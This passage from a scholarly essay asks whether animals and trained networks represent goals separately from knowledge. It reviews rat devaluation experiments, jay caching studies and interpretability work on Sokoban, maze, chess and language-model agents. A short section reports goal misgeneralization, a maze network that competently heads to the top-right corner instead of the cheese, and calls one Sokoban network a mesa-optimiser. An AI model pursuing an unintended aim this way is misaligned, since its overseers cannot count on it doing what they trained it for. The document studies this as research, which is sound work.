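Something inside the agent has to carry the goal from the input to the choice of action, because different goals lead to different actions. But this could be a switch that selects one of many stored routines. The switch would have different settings for "reach the kitchen" and "reach the garage", but the agent would not have to use the setting to work out which actions lead to the kitchen.

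*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes the goal from the agent's input. The agent observes only its own history, so whatever it knows about its situation must be in its memory. This is closer to the position of an animal, which isn't given instructions. However, the paper covers what the memory must contain about how the world responds to actions, not whether it must contain a state that represents an outcome.

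Researchers can also try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, they take a policy and a model of the environment and look for a reward that would make the policy optimal. Many rewards can fit the behaviour in one environment, so they may need to see the agent in several. Even a perfect fit would only describe what the agent does, and a lookup table could behave the same way as a planner. Older theorems about rational choice have the same weakness. They show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of something. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign beliefs and values even to a policy that acts completely at random.

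### What a theorem about goals would need

A theorem that settled the question would have to start with an agent that doesn't receive its goal at every step. The agent might be told the goal once, or have to infer it from the state of its body. It would also have to succeed at many goals in many versions of the world, including new combinations of goal and world.

The theorem would have to prove that the agent keeps its goal in a state that it can combine with whatever it knows. Nayebi's result about memory proves part of this, that an agent must be in different states when different confident bets are right. It doesn't prove that the same goal state has to work with different knowledge. Suppose researchers could copy the state for "water" from a thirsty rat's brain and put it back when the rat was hungry, without changing its map. If the state represents a goal, the rat should set off for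 water by the best route on its current map, even if that route opened after they made the copy.

Success at many goals can't by itself prove that an agent keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, since a large enough lookup table could succeed too. A theorem to that effect would have to limit the agent's size. Suppose there are 100 goals, 100 layouts of a building and 50 positions in each layout. A table with an action for every combination has 500,000 entries. If each position has four exits, maps of all the layouts need only 20,000 entries, and the agent can use them for any goal with one procedure for finding routes. A proof would have to show that every system far smaller than the table must separate goals from knowledge. No existing theorem rules out a compact system of shortcuts that mixes the two. A system like that would be strong evidence against the claim if it did equally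 well on all the combinations but had no goal state that anyone could copy from one case to another.

The goals and circumstances in the theorem would also have to vary independently of each other. A rat that was always thirsty by day and hungry at night could use the time of day instead of representing a goal. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent distinguishes states its goals never require it to tell apart.

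## When animals act on represented goals and when on habit

Experimenters can test directly whether an animal keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, though no known theorem proves that a capable agent must do so. They can change how much the animal values an outcome without changing its knowledge, or change what its actions lead to without making the outcome more or less attractive. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it adjusts to both kinds of change. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. In 1890, William James gave the example of someone who goes upstairs to change for dinner and ends up in bed in a nightgown.

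### Making the food worthless

In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then made the rats ill with lithium chloride injections, after the earned food for some rats and after the free food for others. Rats avoid a food once illness has followed it several times. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

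The last stage has to take place without food so that the rats can't learn a new value for pressing by tasting the pellets again. The free food ensured that both groups had been ill and had the same practice with the lever. A stored value for pressing would have been the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the rats' knowledge of which food the lever produced.

This result is evidence against Papineau's suggestion that a rat's knowledge that pressing brings food may be just a disposition to press when hungry. Both groups were hungry, but only one cut back on pressing. The rat would at least need a disposition to press when that particular food is attractive, which is much closer to a represented goal.

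Drives also explain only part of the rats' behaviour. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press for a new food, then tested them when they were hungry, again without delivering any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how much they pressed unless they had already eaten that food while hungry, in which case they pressed more. The rats first had to learn, by eating the food, what it was worth when they were hungry. Hunger didn't simply push them toward the lever, although Sterelny thinks drives are enough for most animals. The experiment also shows a limit on rats' planning, because they didn't work out in advance that food is worth more when they're hungry.

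A choice between two levers gives better evidence that the outcome helps a rat choose among actions. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes an experiment with two levers that produced different foods. The experimenters let the rats fill up on one food, then gave them both levers for five minutes without any rewards. The rats, even those with a history of cocaine exposure, pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. The sight of a lever could still have reminded them of its food and put them off approaching it. Experimenters can rule this out with a single lever that a rat pushes left for one food and right for the other.

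These results favour the decoupling view, especially Papineau's version, in which a state is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivations. They count against Sterelny's suspicion that only hominids and perhaps a few other species represent goals. But they don't show which selective conditions gave rats this ability, since every rat in these experiments had the same kind of ancestors.

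### Breaking the link between pressing and food

The other test leaves the food attractive and changes what pressing achieves. Suppose a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses and never otherwise. The experimenter then starts to deliver pellets in 5% of the other seconds too. Pressing still comes before food as often as it did, but the difference it makes has fallen to nothing:

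P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

In Dickinson's experiments, rats stopped pressing the lever when they got free food. A rat that simply strengthened whatever action came before food would have kept pressing.

This test alone is weaker evidence for a represented goal than devaluation is. The rat receives food throughout the change, so it has time to learn new values for pressing and for doing nothing. Once both bring the same amount of food, a rat that had learned only these values would also stop pressing, because pressing takes effort. The test shows that rats are sensitive to what their actions cause, but devaluation is needed to show that they combine this knowledge with the outcome's current worth.

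### What practice does to rats

Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets became associated with illness, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats without the aversion. With enough practice, a goal-directed action had apparently become a habit.

*Stimulus control of habits* describes an especially clear case of habit. Rats learned to press one of two levers depending on a signal. The experimenters then used lithium chloride to give half of them an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning. In a test without pellets, these rats still followed the signals and pressed as much as the rats without the aversion. When the experimenters started delivering pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. So the pellets had lost their appeal, but the rats had not taken this into account until pressing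 produced pellets again.

Practice doesn't always turn an action into a habit. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, three groups of rats with extended training ignored devaluation when pressing brought no reward. But the 44 rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* were still sensitive to devaluation after 50 sessions, and again after at least 100. Some of these rats became more sensitive over time and others less.

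The reward schedule may explain part of the difference. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of presses. If one press in three earns a reward, 60 presses earn about 20 rewards and 120 earn about 40. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. If that takes a minute on average, a rat will earn about 10 rewards in ten minutes whether it presses 60 times or 120. Habits tend to form more readily on interval schedules, where rats have less experience of extra presses earning extra rewards. The alcohol-seeking rats that stayed sensitive to devaluation were on a ratio schedule, but so was one of the three groups that ignored it. The schedule therefore can't be the whole explanation.

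A rat that can act on a represented goal often stops doing so in familiar conditions, which gives some support to the fixed-mechanism view. Since the same animal can act on either goals or habit, the distinction does not divide animals into two kinds.

### Habits that may not be habits

Researchers have had more trouble showing that longer training produces habits in people than in other animals. Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys to earn two kinds of snack, for either one day or three, and then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three other teams have since tried and failed to repeat this finding.

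Two of those teams noticed that most of their volunteers kept pressing after either amount of training. They suggested that a single day on the task is enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack, which would make their pressing goal-directed even if it looked automatic. They may not have eaten until they were full, or they may have meant to save the food for later.

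Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money and told participants that one of the two outcomes would now cost them money. Among 107 students, training for three days instead of one didn't make people less sensitive to the change. A statistical analysis placed 71 students in a group that adjusted strongly. This group included 40 of the 52 who trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 who trained for one, the opposite of what a theory of habits predicts. Students who adjusted less also tended to find the devalued outcome less unpleasant. The correlation was only 0.32, so weak devaluation probably doesn't explain every case, but the older data from the two teams showed a similar pattern.

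Ordinary mistakes can also look like habits. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, people responded for a devalued outcome on about 10% of trials, but they also made errors on about 7% of trials in which the outcome was still valuable.

People do show habits when they have to respond very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the old, practised response under time pressure but the right one when they had longer to prepare. This fits the argument that planning takes time an animal may not have. It also suggests that a habit can persist without showing in someone who has time to override it.

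### When to plan and when to trust stored values

A brain that can both plan and use stored values needs a way to choose which method controls behaviour. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that it should use whichever method is currently less uncertain. Planning makes good use of a few experiences, because a rat that learns one new fact can apply it to every plan that involves it. But a brain can't follow every branch of a long plan, and the shortcuts it takes introduce errors that practice doesn't remove. Stored values are unreliable at first because each experience changes them only a little, but they become accurate with practice if conditions stay the same.

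With invented numbers, suppose planning always misjudges an action's value by about 2 units, and a stored value is off by about 6/√n units after n tries. After 4 tries, the stored value is off by 3 units, so the rat should plan. After 9 tries, the two methods are equally accurate. After 36 tries, the stored value is off by only 1 unit, so the rat should rely on it.

Now the experimenter makes the food disgusting while the lever is out of reach. The stored value for pressing is now much too high, but the rat hasn't pressed the lever since the change, so its estimate of the error in that value is still low. It therefore relies on the stored value and keeps pressing when the lever returns. A rat with little training is still planning, and planning takes the food's new worth into account immediately. The theory also predicts that rats will go on planning for longer when a task involves several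 actions and several foods, because they then have less experience from which to learn each stored value.

This argument about when representation is useful differs somewhat from Schulz's, which is that representations can save effort. On Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, the choice between planning and habit depends on accuracy, so even a brain with unlimited energy could have reason to prefer a value learned through long practice to a rough plan. Their account also makes the complexity view more exact. Change favours planning when it makes past rewards a poor guide but leaves the animal's model good enough to use, whereas variety alone does not.

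Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, describe evidence that different brain circuits support planning and habit. As a rodent's behaviour becomes habitual, control shifts from one network through the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, to another. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, have basal ganglia organised in much the same way as those of mammals, so the habit system is probably very old. Planning also requires the hippocampus. At difficult junctions in a maze, rats sometimes pause while the activity of their place cells runs ahead along the possible paths. They do this less once the route is familiar.

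### Jays that store food for later

A hungry rat that presses for pellets is pursuing something it needs now. A harder test is whether an animal can act for a need it doesn't yet have. Scrub-jays are good subjects because they hide food and come back for it. Hiding alone is weak evidence of planning, since jays with nothing suitable to hide will hide stones. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* found no sign that jays prefer to hide food where they can recover it sooner, with delays between 7 minutes and 49 hours. A better test of planning is whether they choose what to hide based on what they will want later.

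A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food loses interest in that food but not in others. In 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used this in an experiment where they gave jays their fill of one food before letting them hide two kinds. Before recovery, they gave some of the birds their fill of the other food, so that these birds would then want the food they had been tired of while hiding. On the first trial, these birds mostly hid what they wanted at the time. On later trials, they shifted toward the food they would want at recovery, although they had just eaten plenty of it. Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, report that another species can distinguish two future desires and store suitable food for each.

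The shift after the first trial has another possible explanation. A jay that recovers food it wants may remember hiding it there, and this memory could strengthen its tendency to hide the same food there again. The bird would be repeating what had worked, without representing a future desire. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected separately that the jays didn't prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

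A related experiment by Raby and colleagues rules out repetition as the explanation. On six mornings, scrub-jays woke up in one of two rooms. They always got breakfast in one and never in the other. Then, one evening, they had their first chance to hide food in both. The birds hid more in the room without breakfast. They couldn't have been repeating a success, because they had never recovered any food there. But they may simply tend to spread food around by hiding it where they haven't seen any. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* adds that the result didn't replicate in Canada jays.

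*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) used a schedule on which planning and spreading food across rooms predict different choices. In the second experiment, a bird visited rooms A, B and C in turn over nine days and found food every other day. A bird that found food on day 1 found it twice in A, once in B and twice in C, and could expect to be in A without food on day 10. If it planned for the next day, it should hide food in A. If it spread its food, it should hide it in B, where it had found food least often.

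The six birds in this experiment did neither. Several divided their food almost equally among the three rooms, including one that hid 9, 8 and 8 items. In the statistical comparison, equal hiding in all three rooms had a probability of 0.72, spreading had 0.16, and planning had 0.002. An earlier experiment with two kinds of food had a similar result. But the birds had to combine a three-day cycle of rooms with a two-day cycle of food, and wild jays have probably never met anything like that, so failing the test is weak evidence that jays can't plan.

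The stronger challenge comes from *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023), which used a computer model to simulate 28 published experiments. The simulated birds have hunger levels, a memory for what they hid where and when, and adjustable tendencies to hide food at each site. Two simple rules change these tendencies. Hunger at a site slowly increases the tendency to hide food there, which accounts for the breakfast result. Finding the food in good condition at recovery strengthens the tendencies that led to hiding it, and finding it spoiled or missing weakens them. The model reproduced 85–90% of the most important statistical results when run with ten times as many birds as the real experiments, and a rival model with explicit planning did no better.

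The model's success doesn't prove that jays lack represented goals. Brea and colleagues adjusted its settings separately for each experiment, and versions that used the same settings for all 28 couldn't account for the differences between them. Still, the model explains the results without representing any future outcome, so for now they fit the view that stored values are enough at least as well as they fit the decoupling view. Recovering food may be different, because the birds adjust where they search to what they hid and how long ago. However, the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that most evidence for such memories in animals comes from finding food, so it's unclear how widely animals can use them.

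### Prey that plan around a predator

The experiments with rats and jays test what animals do, but not whether planning would have helped their ancestors survive. Mugan and MacIver examined this with simulated prey that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator about one and a half times as fast as the prey chased them on 75% of its moves and moved at random on the rest.

Some of the prey planned before each step. They imagined sequences of their own moves and the predator's replies, covering up to 5,000 states, and chose a move that tended to end well. Other prey acted from habit, picking a route by which planning prey had survived and following it to the end whatever the predator did. They favored routes that had worked well before.

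One group of simulations imitated open water with an empty grid, where prey could see one to five squares ahead. Prey that could see further survived more often and benefited more from imagining more states. But habit did about as well as planning at every visual range, because the successful routes were nearly all alike and ran along the edges of the grid.

Another group imitated land. The prey could see any distance unless something was in the way, and the grids had ten levels of clutter, with 20 layouts at each. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy, from which one can calculate how much of the grid the obstacles covered:

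| Clutter | Squares with obstacles | Successful routes | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to about 5% | Much the same each time | No significant difference |
| Medium | About 8–15% | Varied with the predator's moves | Planning prey survived more often |
| High | About 19–32% | Much the same each time | No significant difference |

Medium clutter formed patches of open and closed ground, somewhat like a savanna. The prey had several workable routes, and the best one depended on where the predator was. They could also hide, for instance by moving back and forth behind an obstacle until the predator went the wrong way. With little clutter there was nowhere to hide, and with a lot of it there were few routes. Planning in medium clutter also required being able to see far. Prey that planned but could see no more than five squares did no better than prey that relied on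 habit and had unlimited sight.

Animals can see about a hundred times as far on land as in water, and Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning of this kind therefore became useful after vertebrates left the sea. *A short natural history of mental time travels* adds that most things a fish can see are already within striking range, which favours very fast escape reflexes over deliberation.

The simulations support the complexity view, with an important change. The benefit of planning depends on how many workable futures the prey can see and tell apart, so more clutter isn't always better for planners. The simulations also support combining habit with planning. Mugan and MacIver tested prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected parts. In patchy environments, the survival rate of these prey was not significantly lower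 than that of prey that planned all the time. We would expect this from Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, since the value of a move is most uncertain where many paths meet.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to habit, because a prey animal that follows a route without looking at the predator is worse off than one with even a simple reflex to turn away. A fairer comparison would be between planning and stored values for every combination of the prey's position and the predator's. An empty grid has about 50,000 such combinations, so with four moves in each, the prey would need about 200,000 values, and different ones for every layout. Schulz's argument applies well here, because a map and a model of the predator take far less storage. The simulations also gave the planning prey an accurate map and predator model from the start and ignored the energy and time that planning uses. The prey's only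 goal was to reach safety, so the results show how planning toward a goal can be useful, but not why an animal would need to represent many different goals.

### What insects can do with values

Insects would be a useful test because they have small brains, face many of the same problems as vertebrates, and have evolved separately from them for over 500 million years. Foraging bees fly long distances and use special techniques to open flowers, and only the last step brings nectar. *Phenomenal interface theory*, a 2025 paper, proposes that connections in the mushroom bodies, insect brain regions involved in learning, could link such a sequence to its reward. Such a system could learn which step to take next without representing the nectar, since value can spread backward from a reward to earlier steps.

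Bees also adjust their choices to their condition. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (2026) describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned that one colour meant a large reward in one chamber and another colour meant a small reward in a different chamber. They then saw colours in between. Bees that had just been shaken or trapped, as if by a predator, chose the chamber for the large reward less often. Statistical modelling suggested that they considered a large reward less likely. This is good evidence for value signals of the kind Spurrett describes, and it extends the findings on monkeys' eye movements and rats' choices to insects. It isn't evidence for represented goals, because the bees could have assigned a lower value to the chamber itself.

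A devaluation test for bees could use a colony's need for both pollen and nectar. Bees could learn to push one kind of artificial flower for pollen and pull another for sugar water. The experimenters would then fill the nest with pollen and offer both kinds of flower empty. If the bees switched to pulling on their first visit, they would have to know which action led to which food. If they switched only after collecting unwanted pollen, stored values could explain the switch.

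### The comparison that is missing

Rats, people and jays differ in more than one way and took different tests, so comparing them can't show which conditions favour represented goals. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* suggests that early mammals benefited from planning paths along branches to reach insects and avoid predators, but notes a lack of published studies on whether animals other than mammals pause and mentally try out their options as rats do. Without such studies, it's hard to say whether the ability began with mammals or much earlier.

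A better comparison would use the same test on many pairs of closely related species. Each animal would learn two actions, each earning a different food. The experimenters would then devalue one food, test the animal without rewards, and return the foods to check that the devaluation had worked. They would repeat this after different amounts of training to find out how long each species keeps choosing actions by their outcomes.

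Each pair of species should differ mainly in one condition, because the views make different predictions. If the complexity view is right, species from habitats that vary in ways they can detect should stay sensitive to devaluation for longer than relatives from uniform habitats. Sterelny's account predicts the largest difference between species with many ways to meet the same need and species with only one or two. On the efficiency view, the number of needs that compete for the same actions, and how often their relative importance changes, should matter more. The fixed-mechanism view predicts little difference in any of these cases, except perhaps that animals with more time to act would rely less on habit.

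Even then, related species would also differ in diet and brain size. Experimental evolution could avoid this problem, as it did when fruit flies evolved under associations of different reliability. Researchers could keep some populations where the worth of each food changes from day to day and others where it stays the same, with equally reliable cues and the same number of foods in both. If only the first group evolved to pass the devaluation test, changing worth would be a cause of represented goals, not just a correlate.

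## Whether trained networks that plan also represent their goals

Researchers can record all the activity inside a trained network and change any part of it while the network runs, which nobody can do with a rat. They have found good evidence that several networks plan. But a network trained for a single purpose could be very good at working out routes or moves while that purpose stayed built into its weights. It would then plan well without any internal state that represented the outcome and that researchers could swap for another.

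Suppose researchers could edit the brain of a rat that is running to a pool. If they changed its path or its information about where the pool is, it would still be looking for water. To change its goal, they would have to make it look for grain instead, using the same map.

### Reading a network and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of a network's internal activity. The activity at any point in a network is a list of numbers. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then outputs the answer with the highest score. If the activity is (3, 1), and the weights are (2, −1) for "left" and (−1, 2) for "right", the scores are 5 and −1, so the probe outputs "left". Researchers train the weights on cases where they know the answer and then test the probe on new ones.

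A probe can be accurate even if the network hasn't computed the answer itself, because the network's activity contains a transformed copy of the input and the probe might calculate the answer from that copy. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one trained on the raw input, or on the activity of a network with random weights.

Even information that the network computed may not affect its behaviour, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses it. They can set the relevant activity to zero, replace it with activity from another run (patching), or push it in the direction that a probe associates with a different answer.

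Interventions can mislead too. Any large disturbance may change what a network does, so researchers need to compare their edit with a random one of the same size. If an edit has no effect, the network may have another copy of the information.

### A Sokoban agent without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement on small boards with four boxes. The network had no built-in world model or planning procedure. It has three layers, and information goes through all of them three times before each move. The boards varied throughout training, but the aim was always to get the boxes onto the targets.

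Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would represent two things about each square: whether and from which side the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The probes for a square read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for it, so each probe had just 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself. Drawing their predictions for every square as arrows mostly gives connected paths from boxes to targets.

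The paths also grow over time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once, and the network sometimes replaces a path that turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions. At about the stage of training when the probes could read its plans well, the network also began to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

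To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed boards with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to give the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle.

| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
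|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Route for a box | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Route for a box, random direction | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random edits varied a lot in their success, but the trained edits did better on average in every layer. This is strong evidence that the network plans and acts on its plans, but weaker evidence that it represents its goals, because the edits changed only the agent's route. The agent still put every box on a target.

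### Paths, targets and the aim of the game

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already found plans that influence behaviour in networks of this type and in a ResNet, a common design that doesn't repeat its layers. So planning in Sokoban doesn't seem to depend on one unusual architecture.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how such a network plans. They used a separately trained network with the same design as the one Bush and colleagues studied. Its activity is divided into 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 58%. Erasing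 the other 37 reduced it by only 11%. The difference in the number of channels erased doesn't explain this, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41%.

They also found that earlier probes had partly relied on channels that correlated with the plan but didn't affect behaviour, so even an accurate probe can partly misidentify where the plan is represented. Editing the agent's path channels directly changed its move in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on a probe. For boxes the gap was small, at 86% and 83%.

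Connections between the channels extend a path one square at a time in the direction of movement. They serve as part of a world model, since they capture where each push leads. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that extend paths, which enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle even though it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

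Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself searches for ways to meet an objective, and that the activity in its path channels works as a learned measure of value. This measure differs from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, because the activity along a path doesn't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because that path connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

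There is good evidence that the network searches, but it is less clear whether it represents its objective. Several of its channels hold the locations of targets, and plans grow backward from these locations, so the network represents the targets and uses them. But the rule that boxes belong on targets appears to lie in the connections that start the paths there. Someone who wanted the same network to gather the boxes in a corner could perhaps make it represent the targets as being in that corner. But there is no known state that they could change from "boxes on targets" to "boxes in the corner" while the locations of the targets stayed the same.

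We would expect this from the training. Every puzzle had the same aim, so a separate state representing the aim would never have helped the network.

### A maze network with two aims

A network can learn the wrong aim without losing any skill, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a network trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned almost the same reward. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes walked competently to the top right and ignored the cheese. Shah and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of failure in other systems that year.

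A network that competently pursues the wrong thing may represent it as a goal, but a fixed tendency to head up and to the right could produce the same behavior. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of the maze network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They began with about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The network usually went to the cheese. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice in 82% of cases, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

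The straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese still mattered after accounting for the number of steps in the path. Nearby cheese seems to attract the network even when a wall makes the path long. This is more like a response to a cue than a plan to get cheese, since the effort needed to reach the cheese depends on the length of the path.

Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, whose activity encodes where the cheese is. They replaced this activity with activity from other mazes. The network's most likely choice at the fork changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the network mainly, but not entirely, by encoding where the cheese is.

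Another edit changed only one number out of 32,768, raising the activity at one spot in one channel. This often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese, but it worked poorly for places far from the usual route to the top right. Mini and colleagues measured success by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen spot. In medium-sized mazes without cheese, this was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the spot worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

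Mini and colleagues call these markers goal representations. The markers represent the location of a target, and moving one makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. This would be like moving the pool on the rat's map, which would leave the rat still looking for water. A marker for the cheese could serve as a goal or just as information about where a familiar attraction is, and moving it doesn't distinguish the two.

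Mini and colleagues identified circuits for the cheese but not for the network's other aim, the top-right corner. The tendency to go there may be a fixed mechanism spread through the weights, which would explain why an edited marker is more effective when it lies near the route to the corner.

Researchers could test this by training a network on mazes that contain both cheese and a coin, with an instruction to find one or the other. If they could switch the network from seeking the cheese to seeking the coin without moving either marker, they would have found something much closer to a goal.

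### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program written by engineers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in one pass. They wanted to know whether it looks ahead to later moves or just recognises good moves from patterns in the current position.

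They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, since look-ahead is more likely to matter there. They looked at the move the player makes after the opponent's reply, a move the network has no immediate need to predict. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered copy of the position in which the original best move was no longer as good. They then ran the network on the original position and, one square at a time, replaced its activity for that square with its activity from the altered position.

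The square where the player's later move would end turned out to be unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% would fall to

e^(−1.88) / (1 + e^(−1.88)) ≈ 13%.

Among the squares without an obvious role, even the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

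Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other parts follow how knights, bishops and rooks move, and seem to help the network work out what a piece would do on its new square. A simple probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

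These results leave open whether the network compares several lines of play, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it does in some positions. When Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to the alternative. The network also held some information about the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, though a probe read this move much less accurately than nearer ones. How much the later moves mattered depended strongly on the type of position. Probes could also read the opponent's moves, but patching showed no clear direct effect from them, which illustrates the gap between decoding and use.

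In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer version of the network and found that it processes candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position the network could give checkmate at once with its queen, but it gave that move a probability of only 29% and a pawn capture 36%. They traced the checkmate's low probability to too much weight on defending against threats linked to one of the opponent's possible targets, a pawn near the king.

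A network's other preferences can also override good look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

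The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. The network could identify the better outcome when given the resulting positions, but it didn't choose its moves by comparing them. Abel and Ho say that goals control behaviour, whereas a desire may have no effect on what someone does. On that view, the estimate of winning isn't a goal of the part of the network that chooses moves, even though it tracks the purpose of the game.

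Sandmann and colleagues' edit comes closest to changing what a network favours while leaving its look-ahead in place. But a bias toward safe moves is only a value signal and doesn't represent winning.

The training partly explains this. The network learned to predict a planner, because it was trained to match the choices of a search program. It also developed some look-ahead of its own, which supports the suggestion in the learned-optimization argument that predicting planners can teach a network to plan. But the program always searched for wins, so the network never needed to represent any other aim. A network trained on both ordinary chess and a version where players win by losing all their pieces would be a better place to look for an internal state that represents the goal, because it would have to treat the same position differently depending on the aim.

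### A language model on a grid

Language models are a more promising case because they have trained on a far greater variety of goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B text grids with symbols for the walls, the agent and a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The model wrote out reasoning before each move.

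The model chose worse moves on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its choices' quality. A fixed tendency like the maze network's pull toward the top right would have made the quality vary across these changes. The model also succeeded in every trial where it had to fetch a key and open a door before reaching the goal.

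However, when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which left the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A habit or a value signal for keys would explain this behavior at least as well as a goal of collecting them.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activity just before it began to reason. A linear probe identified only 39% of squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, but a more powerful one identified 76%. The reconstructed maps tended to show the goal on several neighbouring squares, though the best single guess of its location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

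The more powerful a probe is, the more of its answer it may be computing itself instead of reading from the network. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by decoding the model's plans with probes of three sizes. The largest didn't do best overall, which suggests that the probes weren't just solving the mazes themselves. Before the model reasoned, the middle-sized probe predicted the model's next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

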